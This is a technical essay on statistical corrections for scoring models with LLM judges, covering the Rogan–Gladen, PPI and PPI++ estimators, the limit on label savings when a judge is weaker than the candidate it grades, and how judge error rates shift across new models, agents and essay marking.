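Suppose the grader accepts 78% of 1,000 unlabelled outputs. On 200 labelled outputs, it accepts 76% and the experts accept 78%. The grader's acceptance rate was 2 points too low there, so we add 2 points to its rate on the unlabelled outputs and get 80%. We don't need to know its sensitivity or specificity, or why it makes mistakes.

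PPI can be less precise than using the experts' labels alone. The grader in the example is wrong about 14% of outputs, so the gap between its verdicts and the experts' labels is nearly as noisy as the labels themselves. Adding the noise in the grader's average brings PPI's margin of error to 5.8 points, slightly wider than the 5.5 points from the labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the grader only as much weight as it deserves:

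PPI++ estimate = experts' average + λ × (grader's average on the unlabelled outputs − grader's average on the labelled outputs)

If λ is 0, the estimate is the experts' average, and if λ is 1, it is plain PPI. The best λ depends mainly on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the experts' labels, and here it is about 0.47. The experts' average was 78%, and the grader accepted 2 points more of the unlabelled outputs than of the labelled ones. That suggests the labelled sample was slightly worse than the candidate's usual work, so PPI++ raises the estimate by 0.47 × 2 points, to 78.9%.

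Its margin is 4.7 points. The experts would have had to label about 280 outputs to get the same margin without the grader. Even with unlimited grader verdicts, the margin would only match what the experts could get by labeling about 300 outputs on their own.

### Which method is more precise

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods and give a variance formula for each. The table applies the formulas to a candidate with a true score of 80%, 200 randomly chosen labelled outputs and 1,000 others, first with the grader from the example and then with a much better one:

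| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.9 | ±4.4 |
| PPI | ±5.8 | ±4.0 |
| PPI++ | ±4.7 | ±3.5 |

The order of the last three rows is expected from theory. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. They also prove that for pass-or-fail grading, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

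The difference is much larger with poor graders. As J approaches zero, λ does too, so PPI++ relies increasingly on the expert labels, whereas Rogan–Gladen divides by a number close to zero. Chen and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They labelled a tenth of each set of 414 to 494 votes and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, with an estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

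However, 41 to 49 labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing, even with the better method.

The claim by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic that PPI++ intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data" holds only for large samples, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch*. PPI++ has to estimate λ from the same few labels it uses to correct the score, and errors in λ add noise. If the grader's verdicts are random, PPI++ is always slightly worse than using the labels alone.

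Mani and colleagues also derive how good a grader has to be for PPI++ to help. Their simplest result assumes the data follow a bell curve, so it is only a rough guide for pass-or-fail grading. With m labels, the correlation between grader and experts must exceed 1/√(m/2 − 2), which is 0.35 for 20 labels, 0.21 for 49 and 0.10 for 200. The weakest judges in the Arena comparison had a correlation of about 0.14, so PPI++ should not have been expected to help there.

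The usual PPI++ interval can also be too narrow, because it treats λ as known and is therefore always narrower than the interval from labels alone. On a dataset of protein predictions with 20 labels, it contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting fixes this by choosing λ on one half of the labels, making the estimate with the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. Cross-fitting needs a slightly better grader to be useful (the thresholds above already allow for this), but its intervals were about as reliable as those from labels alone.

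### Reusing labels

Rogan–Gladen uses labels to estimate the grader's error rates, not to measure the candidate. If those rates are the same for every candidate, evaluators can label one calibration set and use it for all of them. This is a large advantage over PPI and PPI++, which need new labels for each candidate.

Suppose ten candidates all have true scores near 80%, and the experts can label 200 outputs in total. Direct labelling allows 20 outputs per candidate and gives a margin of 17.5 points. PPI++ reduces this to roughly 14 points. Rogan–Gladen gives every candidate the same 9.4-point margin as before, because it uses all 200 labels to correct each candidate's score. With about three candidates, Rogan–Gladen and direct labelling would have equal margins.

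That saving depends on the error rates staying the same. If they change, the correction magnifies the mistake by a factor of 1/J. Checking for a change takes some labels for each candidate, so part of the saving often can't be achieved, as Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

With any of these methods, evaluators can replace the grader without collecting new labels, by running the new grader on the outputs that experts have already labelled.

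### When the calibration set differs from the test set

Calibration sets are often older than the model being evaluated. Suppose the experts labelled outputs from an earlier model that was right only 50% of the time, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity have not changed since. The grader accepted 60% of those outputs, so it overestimated that model's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

Rogan–Gladen still gives the new candidate 80%, because it uses only the sensitivity and specificity. PPI treats the grader's 10-point overestimate as unchanged, so it subtracts 10 points from the raw score of 78% and gives 68%. PPI++ does even worse, because it starts from the old model's 50%. With a λ of 0.5, it gives 50 + 0.5 × (78 − 60), or 59%.

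Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the true score was 50% and the share of correct outputs in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

A λ of 1/J, or 1.67, would have given the right answer, since 50 + 1.67 × 18 is 80. Fiedler shows that this λ works in general and makes PPI++ identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimator. So PPI++ can reuse labels too, but only under the same assumption and with the same instability when J is small.

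If the labels are a random sample of the candidate's own outputs, PPI is the safer choice. It stays correct even if the grader is biased towards long answers or makes most of its errors on one topic, because the labelled sample has the same mix of lengths and topics as the full set of outputs. With an older calibration set, Rogan–Gladen can correct for a change in the share of correct outputs, but not for a change in the grader's error rates. If those rates depend on answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and averaging the results in proportion to group size. This needs enough labels in every group.

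PPI and PPI++ work unchanged for scores on a scale, since they only use averages. Rogan–Gladen needs the probability that the grader gives each wrong mark for each correct one, which on a scale from 1 to 6 means estimating 30 error rates instead of two.

These methods can give quite different answers on the same data, so evaluators should choose one before seeing the results. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report which estimator they used, where the labels came from, and the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals for all three.

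### Putting bounds on the error rates

Doing better than PPI++ requires an extra assumption. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) assume that the grader's error rates lie within known bounds. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates the true score, sensitivity and specificity by choosing the values allowed by those bounds that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable.

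The method also uses a small set of expert labels, because bounds alone would leave the true score too uncertain. If we knew only that the sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.95 and the specificity between 0.6 and 0.8, a raw score of 78% would be compatible with any true score from 69% to 89%. By default, the method also takes the bounds from the expert labels, using the range that contains each rate with 75% probability. For the grader in the example, that would be roughly 0.86 to 0.93 for sensitivity and 0.64 to 0.75 for specificity.

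With few labels, an unconstrained fit can produce implausible error rates, which the bounds prevent. Shen and colleagues tested the method on data about toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. Its mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the reduction that 10% more labels would give. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest.

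The basic version assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same candidate, that verdicts on different outputs are independent, and that the error rates are the same for all outputs. The grouped version assumes constant error rates only within each group.

The true error rates also have to lie within the bounds, or close to them. By design, each default range misses the true rate about a quarter of the time. Bounds in the wrong place cause a bias that more data doesn't remove. In the example, fixing the sensitivity at 0.95 when it was really 0.9 would make the estimate settle near 74% instead of 80%, given enough grader verdicts. For a candidate that is usually right, a mistake about sensitivity biases the estimate more than an equal mistake about specificity. Shen and colleagues' theory covers only error rates fixed at exact values, so the evidence for taking the bounds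 from the same labels comes from their experiments.

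## Grading a model that is stronger than its grader

The corrections above work with any grader, but a poor grader saves few expert labels. This matters most when a new model comes out, because it may be better than every model available to judge it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is judging, its verdicts can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. They also showed how badly such a judge's uncorrected scores can distort a ranking.

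### Using the judge's own answers as the key

Suppose we have no answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions, so we use a judge's answers instead. The judge is right on 70. Candidate A is right on the same 70 and 10 others, and candidate B is right on the same 70 and 20 others.

| | True score | Matches the judge, both right | Matches the judge, both wrong | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 80% | 70 | 20 | 90% |
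| Candidate B | 90% | 70 | 10 | 80% |

When a judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and the candidates err only where the judge also errs, the better candidate gets the lower score. Two wrong answers to such a question are always the same, so the judge accepts every mistake the candidates make and rejects every correct answer to a question it got wrong. The raw score is the judge's accuracy plus (1 − true score), so it falls by one point for every point of real improvement. If the judge is 70% accurate, a perfect candidate would get 70%, and an exact copy of the judge would get 100%.

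Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever all the candidates are right on every yes-or-no question the judge gets right. Real models don't meet this condition exactly, but earlier research on image and text classifiers found that a better classifier is usually right on the individual examples a weaker one gets right.

When a judge's answers serve as the key to a four-option test, a candidate's wrong answer is still marked wrong if it differs from the judge's, but the ranking of candidates can still suffer. Dorner and colleagues took Claude Sonnet's answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and simulated better models by correcting some of the wrong ones. Using GPT-4's answers as the key, 84% of which were right, heavily distorted the ranking of these models. In a more realistic test, using Llama 3 70B's answers (79% right) scrambled the order of the ten best models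 on a public leaderboard but didn't fully reverse it.

The damage comes more from shared mistakes than from the number of mistakes. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. The answer key it produced preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

Model rankings can also be stable across real judges. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), three judges gave clearly different scores to the same proofs but ranked the models in largely the same order. The judges read the proofs rather than comparing final answers with their own.

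### What an agreement rate guarantees

Agreement with experts, which people often cite to defend a judge (such as GPT-4's 85% on MT-Bench), doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes are mostly wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. If a judge agrees with experts on a share r of the outputs, its mistakes on the other 1 − r could all be wrong acceptances or all be wrong rejections, so the raw score can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r.

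Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 85% of the outputs from each of two candidates, A and B. A has a true score of 60%, and all of the judge's mistakes on it are wrong acceptances, so its raw score is 75%. B has a true score of 85%, and all of the judge's mistakes on it are wrong rejections, so its raw score is 70%. A's raw score is therefore 5 points higher than B's, although its true score is 25 points lower.

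An 85% agreement rate alone guarantees the right order only for candidates more than 30 points apart. To guarantee the order of two candidates 2 points apart, the judge would need over 99% agreement on both. These figures assume the worst case, in which all of the judge's mistakes raise one candidate's score and lower the other's. A real judge is unlikely to do this with two similar models. The agreement rate can't rule it out, but separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each candidate can.

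### The limit of two

Expert labels can remove the grader's bias, but the grader is useful only to the extent that it reduces the number of labels needed. Dorner and colleagues measure this reduction with the sample efficiency factor, the number of expert labels needed without the grader divided by the number needed with it for the same precision. If 200 expert labels plus the grader's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 300 expert labels alone, the factor is 1.5.

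The factor depends on the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth:

squared correlation = J² × true score × (1 − true score) / [raw score × (1 − raw score)]

sample efficiency factor ≤ 1 / (1 − squared correlation)

PPI++ reaches this limit when grader verdicts are unlimited. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better, provided the experts label a random sample and the method uses only those labels and the grader's pass-or-fail verdicts. A method is unbiased if its estimates are right on average, whatever the candidate's true score and the grader's error rates.

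By the main theorem, if the grader's agreement with the truth is at least 50% and no higher than the candidate's true score, the squared correlation is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most 2.

Dorner and colleagues prove this by writing the squared correlation in terms of agreement, true score and specificity, then using calculus to check every possible maximum. A shorter argument, close to the one they use for graded verdicts, shows why it is true. In this argument, b is the true score.

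1. Without a grader, the variance of a single label is b(1 − b).
2. Suppose we have to guess each label from the verdict. Believing the verdict is wrong at least 1 − b of the time, because the grader makes at least as many mistakes as the candidate. Ignoring it and always guessing "correct" is wrong exactly 1 − b of the time. Always guessing "incorrect", or guessing the opposite of the verdict, is wrong at least half of the time. So no rule has an error rate below 1 − b.
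3. If a verdict leaves a probability g that the output is correct, the best guess is wrong with probability g or 1 − g, whichever is smaller. The variance that remains is g(1 − g), which is at least half of that error probability.
4. On average, the remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. As a share of the original variance, that is 1/(2b), which is never less than half.

The grader's verdicts can remove at most half of the variance, so they can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 2. The argument also gives a slightly tighter limit of 2b, where b is the candidate's true score. For a candidate with a true score of 90%, the factor can't exceed 1.8.

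Most graders fall well short of this. The table shows four graders that each agree with the truth on 90% of outputs from a candidate whose true score is also 90%:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw score | Squared correlation | Sample efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | none | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 91% | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 82% | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 0.89 | 1.00 | 80% | 0.44 | 1.8 |

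Two hundred labels plus an unlimited number of verdicts from the grader in the second row are equivalent to about 243 labels, even though the grader has 90% agreement and a raw score only a point too high. Its J is 0.40, so the squared correlation is 0.16 × 0.09 / (0.91 × 0.09), or 0.18, and the factor is 1/(1 − 0.18), or about 1.2.

Dorner and colleagues show that J is a better guide to the factor than agreement is, because when J is positive, the squared correlation always lies between 4b(1 − b)J² and J. In their data, the factor was usually much nearer to the lower end.

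The factor is even smaller when a judge grades yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key. If the candidate is right on every question the judge gets right, and the judge is right more than half the time, the factor can't exceed 1.125. For candidate B in the earlier example, it would be 1.03.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated many corrected comparisons and found that judges became worth using at a squared correlation of about 0.4, where they increased the effective number of labels roughly 1.5 times. At 0.2 or below, they gave little or no reliable benefit. By that standard, the grader with a factor of 1.2 isn't worth using. A judge that meets the theorem's conditions can reach 0.4 only if the candidate's true score is at least 83% and nearly all of the judge's mistakes are wrong rejections.

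### Labels and capability

The theorem limits how many expert labels a judge can save, but it doesn't limit how capable a model can be measured to be. Measuring a true score of 90% to within 2 points at 95% confidence takes about 860 labels from experts working alone. The judge with a factor of 1.2 reduces that to about 710, and one with the best possible factor of 1.8 reduces it to 480. In each case, the score can be as precise as the labeling budget allows, however much better the candidate is than the judge.

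The theorem assumes that experts can tell which outputs are correct. If they can't, a weak judge won't help, but the obstacle is the lack of reliable labels.

A stronger candidate also doesn't automatically meet the theorem's conditions. On yes-or-no questions with the judge's answers as the key, agreement is the judge's accuracy, so a more accurate candidate always meets them. When a judge marks essays or code, its agreement with experts depends on how hard the marking is. There is some evidence that models judge better on tasks they can do themselves. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that judges picked the better of two responses 87.7% of the time on queries where they could improve a response unaided, and 72.2% of the time on queries where they needed a user's feedback to do so. Lin and colleagues also found judges more accurate on questions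 they could answer, though the link was mostly weak. To assess whether the conditions hold, evaluators can estimate the agreement and the true score from the labels they already need for the correction.

### From GPT-4 to current models

Dorner and colleagues tested their limit on models that are now old. On MMLU, they used each judge's answers as the key and calculated the best possible factor for a range of candidates. The factor stayed below 2 except when the leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, a case the theorem doesn't cover. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

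They also calculated the factor for GPT-4's verdicts on the six MT-Bench models, using experts' votes as the truth. It was close to 2 for some models but always below it. This is weaker support for the theorem than it seems, because the true score on MT-Bench is a win rate, which depends on the opponents and may be only 50% for an excellent model. A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time will then usually fall outside the theorem's conditions. If wins and losses are equally common and the judge's mistakes are evenly split, 85% agreement gives a factor of 1.96 by arithmetic alone.

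Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with models from 2025 or 2026, but published error rates for newer judges are enough to calculate the factor. The table uses the solar-cell answers and legal criteria from earlier sections, and the votes on Claude Opus 4 that Chen and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena. For the Arena rows, I assume a win rate of 50%. The error rates in those rows are rough because each comes from fewer than 50 labels.

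| Judge | Task | Agreement | True score | Best possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Solar-cell answers, no reference | 85% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Solar-cell answers, with reference | 99% | 20% | about 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Legal answers, one criterion at a time | 87% | 68% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 50% (assumed) | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4 against Qwen3-235B | 57% | 50% (assumed) | 1.0 |

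In every row the agreement is higher than the true score, so the theorem would allow a factor above 2. Only the judge with a reference answer clearly exceeds 2. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.2, which agreed with 68% of human preferences in comparisons involving a 2023 version of GPT-4. If wins and mistakes are evenly split, that gives a factor of about 1.2. Better models haven't made judges much more useful for predicting people's preferences.

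Suppose GPT-5.4, the judge in the legal example, keeps the same sensitivity and specificity as candidates improve. For a candidate that meets 90% of the criteria, the judge's agreement would be about 89%, so the theorem would apply, and the factor would fall from 2.0 to 1.5. For a candidate that meets 95%, the factor would be 1.3. The judge would be no worse, but there would be fewer mistakes to find, and its false alarms would increasingly outnumber them.

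### Ways around the limit

The theorem doesn't apply if the grader makes fewer mistakes than the candidate, which is likely when checking is much easier than solving. The solar-cell judge with a reference answer is an extreme case of this. Dorner and colleagues suggest that training a specialised grader could also work where there is plenty of training data.

The judge must make far fewer mistakes than the candidate to raise the limit much. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the candidate, where ε is at most 1, the limit becomes 2/ε. If the candidate is wrong 10% of the time and the judge 2%, ε is 0.2 and the limit is 10, though even the best pass-or-fail grader with a 2% error rate would reach only about 5.4. If the next candidate is wrong 1% of the time, the judge's error rate must fall to 0.2% to keep the limit at 10.

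A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show whether the judge was 55% or 99% sure. Dorner and colleagues tested graded verdicts by using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each candidate's answer on MMLU, and the factor rose for every candidate. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. They prove that PPI++ still has a limit of 2 with graded verdicts if the judge, after its scores are converted to accurate probabilities, is no better than the candidate in an analogous sense. They couldn't extend this proof to every unbiased method.

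The theorem assumes that experts label a random sample. But if the grader is nearly always right when it accepts an output, experts can learn more by concentrating on the outputs it rejected.

Among the graders with 90% agreement, the one with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 rejects 18% of outputs, and half of those are correct. If experts label a random sample, only 18% of their labels go to these uncertain cases. Giving these cases half of the labels, and weighting the results to compensate, raises the factor from 1.6 to 2.8. If the specificity is 1, every accepted output is correct, so experts need to label only the rejected outputs, and the factor rises from 1.8 to 9. For the grader with a specificity of 0.45, the best allocation raises the factor only from 1.2 to 1.3.

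These figures assume that we know in advance how reliable the grader's acceptances are. If we are wrong, we will have put the fewest labels where the grader's undetected mistakes are. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found this in practice in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using three datasets of human preferences and one on whether cited sources support the answers of 19 systems. Giving some groups of outputs more labels than others helped considerably in some cases but increased the error when a judge was confident about outputs on which people's verdicts varied.

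The simpler method they recommend starting with divides the outputs into about ten groups by the judge's score, labels the same proportion of each group at random, and averages the group results, weighted by group size. Adding the best fixed correction of the PPI type reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the grouping and the correction use the same information. With pass-or-fail verdicts, this kind of grouping is as precise as PPI++ in large samples, so it can't beat the limit of 2.

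Grouping by topic could help more, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some topics. Dorner and colleagues checked the 57 subjects in MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below 2 in every subject. When those two models judged GPT-4, the factor was above 2 in six subjects with one judge and in one subject with the other. Kim (2026) calculates in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that allocating more labels to topics where the judge is less reliable saves up to 12.9% of the labels when its reliability varies greatly (squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.1), but barely 2% when the gap is moderate (0.6 and 0.3).

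Adaptive methods choose which questions to label based on the results so far, or on where another model's answers suggest labels will be most informative. A weaker model can therefore help evaluate a stronger one without judging its answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 guided the choice of questions for evaluating the 9-billion version. On a corrected version of MMLU, 144 labels chosen this way gave the same precision as 200 random ones.

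But such gains are unreliable. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that no rule for choosing questions was best on every dataset and that random choice was competitive. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested a more flexible adaptive method on eight datasets. It usually beat an older adaptive method, but comparisons with random sampling and PPI showed that adapting can reduce precision.

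More precise scores don't always give a better ranking. Liu and colleagues found that a method could score individual systems with lower average error and still be worse at picking the best one, because a ranking depends on the differences between scores. Dorner and colleagues note that a correction can be tuned separately for each pair of candidates, but the results may then be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

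Most benchmarks have already been run on dozens of models, so evaluators know which questions are hard and which ones the same models tend to get right. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses these results to predict how a new model will do and to choose which questions to ask it. On two collections of benchmarks, this method matched the precision of random sampling with a fifth as many questions in the best case. It doesn't need a judge, but it does need results from earlier models, which a new benchmark written for frontier models doesn't have.

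The theorem covers methods that must work whatever the grader's error rates are, so each new candidate model needs its own labels. Reusing an old calibration set with the Rogan–Gladen estimator avoids this limit. The bounds from Shen and colleagues can also help if they come from earlier studies. Both approaches rely on the old error rates still holding, at least roughly, for the new model, whereas Dorner and colleagues treat the grader's bias as unknown for every candidate.

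## Establishing that a grader works on a newly released model

Evaluators can measure a grader's error rates only on outputs that already exist. When a new model comes out, they usually keep the same grader and assume that its error rates haven't changed. This assumption can fail if the new model writes longer answers, makes subtler mistakes or finds unexpected solutions.

*Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) quotes a case of this from Anthropic's announcement of the model. In one benchmark task, a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow changes to those tickets, so the benchmark's expected answer is a refusal. Opus 4.5 found a legitimate way round the rule by upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights. The grader would reject this correct answer, an error that would not have shown up with a weaker model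 that simply refused.

### One judge and two candidates

Fiedler measured how much a judge's error rates can differ between two candidates of similar ability. The candidates, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge saw each candidate's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer key supplied the reference labels, so the study needed no experts.

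Fiedler estimated the error rates on a random third of the questions and the scores on the rest. On biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.99 | |
| Specificity | 0.35 | 0.40 | |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 | |
| Raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
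| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

(The estimates are medians over many resamples, so the columns don't subtract exactly.)

Gemma 3 was better than Qwen, but its raw score was almost 13 points lower. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the grader's error rates on Qwen's answers widened the gap to 33 points in Qwen's favour (95% interval 19 to 49). An evaluator who had labelled Qwen's answers first and treated Gemma as the new model would have reported this result.

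The judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Applying the judge's sensitivity on Qwen's answers, 0.99, to Gemma therefore meant wrongly assuming that nearly every Gemma answer it rejected was incorrect, and dividing by a J of 0.38 made the resulting error larger.

Using separate error rates no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the interval for the difference between Gemma and Qwen ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified which model was better, but it overestimated the difference by about 10 points, and its interval excluded the true value. The overestimate was probably due to chance in how the questions were split. PPI++ relies heavily on the labelled answers when the judge is this poor, and Gemma seems to have done better on those answers than on the rest, and Qwen worse.

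A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen, so it was also worse at grading the model from its own family. Both judges accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which suggests that something in those answers was the cause. Perhaps Gemma 3 often chose the right option with thin or faulty reasoning. The judges graded the reasoning while the reference labels recorded the final letter, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been fair criticism.

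Both candidates are small, and two frontier models may well differ less. But many people compare small models from different developers, and nothing about these two suggested in advance that the judge would treat them so differently.

### Checking whether the error rates have changed

If an evaluator corrects a new model's score using error rates from an older one, the expected error in the corrected score is

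[true score × change in sensitivity − (1 − true score) × change in specificity] / old J

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026) and Fiedler derive versions of this formula. For Gemma 3, the formula predicts an error of about −46 points. The actual error was −52, and the difference came from sampling noise.

Two models can have the same J and still need different corrections, so checking whether J differs between the candidates, as Fiedler recommends, can miss this problem. If the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.9 on the old model to 0.8 on the new one, and its specificity rises from 0.7 to 0.8, J stays at 0.6. But a new model with a true score of 80% would get a raw score of 68%, and correcting that with the old model's sensitivity and specificity would lower it to 63%.

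Something like this happened with Fiedler's engineering questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for the difference in J included zero, so the check found no problem. But the judge's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma 3 than for the other candidate (0.64 against 0.80), and the correction with shared error rates put the two 20.8 points apart when the true gap was 1.2. On mathematics, the same judge's sensitivity differed clearly between the candidates while its J did not. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore better, but it can also fail. With Gemma 4 31B judging mathematics, neither comparison detected a difference, and the shared correction still gave a confident gap of 5.7 points between two almost equal models.

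An interval that includes zero shows only that the sample was too small to detect a difference. In biology, with about 239 labelled answers per candidate, the interval for the difference in J was ±0.17. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 2,600 labelled answers per candidate. Anyone with that many labels for the new model could use them to measure it directly. Reusing old error rates saves money only if earlier checks on several models have shown that the rates are stable.

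### Longer tasks

Error rates may change more when the candidate is an agent, a model that completes a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. A judge has to read the whole record of what the agent did, and a more capable agent may attempt longer tasks. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges grading web agents. The judges accepted 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs also tend to involve harder tasks, but a sensitivity measured on short runs would still be wrong for an agent that produces long ones.

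An evaluator could try to reuse the old labels by correcting the scores for each kind of run with the grader's error rates on old runs of the same kind, such as long runs. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 groups, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 old labels, only 21% of the new agent's runs fell into groups that had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the corrected scores were still wrong by 7.7 points on average. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's runs reduced the average error to about 2 points.

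They therefore recommend a random audit of each new agent by default. The evaluator gives every run a known chance of selection, has people label the selected runs, and combines these labels with the judge's verdicts using a method closely related to PPI++. The audit doesn't require the judge's error rates to be the same as they were on any earlier model.

Evaluators should either fix the size of the audit in advance or use intervals designed for repeated checking. Ordinary intervals are unreliable when an evaluator looks at the result after each label and stops once it seems decisive. In simulations where the evaluator checked an ordinary 95% interval after every run, the interval stayed correct throughout in only 53.5% of cases. An interval designed for repeated checking was wider but stayed correct in 99.5%.

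### How trained judges age

Some judges are language models given only a prompt. Others are trained further on examples of good and bad grading, which come from whatever models existed at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to these trained judges as the models they grade improve.

In one study, researchers divided nine open models into a weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. From each model, they collected pairs of answers to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. They then trained judges to pick the correct answer, using three base models and three training methods, and tested every judge on both groups.

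All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models', by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This may just be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Better evidence that the judges were out of date is that training them on the stronger models' answers instead improved their accuracy on those answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The retrained judges lost at most 3.3 points on the weaker models' answers, so replacing an old judge with a retrained one sacrifices little accuracy.

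New questions were a bigger problem for the trained judges than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions absent from their training than on new answers to questions they had trained on, by up to 10.2 points. A new model often arrives with a new benchmark, so a trained judge may face both changes at once. The trained judges had 8 to 24 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show how quickly a frontier model prompted to act as a judge goes out of date.

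### The same essay marker at three universities

Changing who writes the outputs can affect how well a judge works, even when the judge is a frontier model. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The students take the place of the candidate model here. Agreement with the official marks, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more, was at best 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan.

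The average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and differences in the mix of good and bad assignments accounted for only 12% of that gap. The rest came from less accurate marking of assignments with similar grades. Some of that inaccuracy may come from the official marks, because each assignment had only one and human markers may be less consistent at one university than at another.

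No model or prompt was consistently best, either. GPT-5.4 agreed most closely with the official marks at Cambridge and least closely at Manchester Metropolitan. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each model, and the best prompt was different for all three. A prompt's ranking at one university barely predicted its ranking at another, but this comparison used only 27 to 87 assignments per university, so much of that inconsistency could be noise.

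All three models also kept their marks close to the middle of the scale. They gave the weakest assignments (below 50) about 12 marks too many and first-class ones (70 and above) about 12 too few. Noise in the official marks would exaggerate this pattern but probably can't explain all of it. If automated graders treat the outputs of language models in the same way, a grader validated on average outputs would increasingly underrate a model as it improved, and the grader's agreement with experts on the older outputs would not reveal this.

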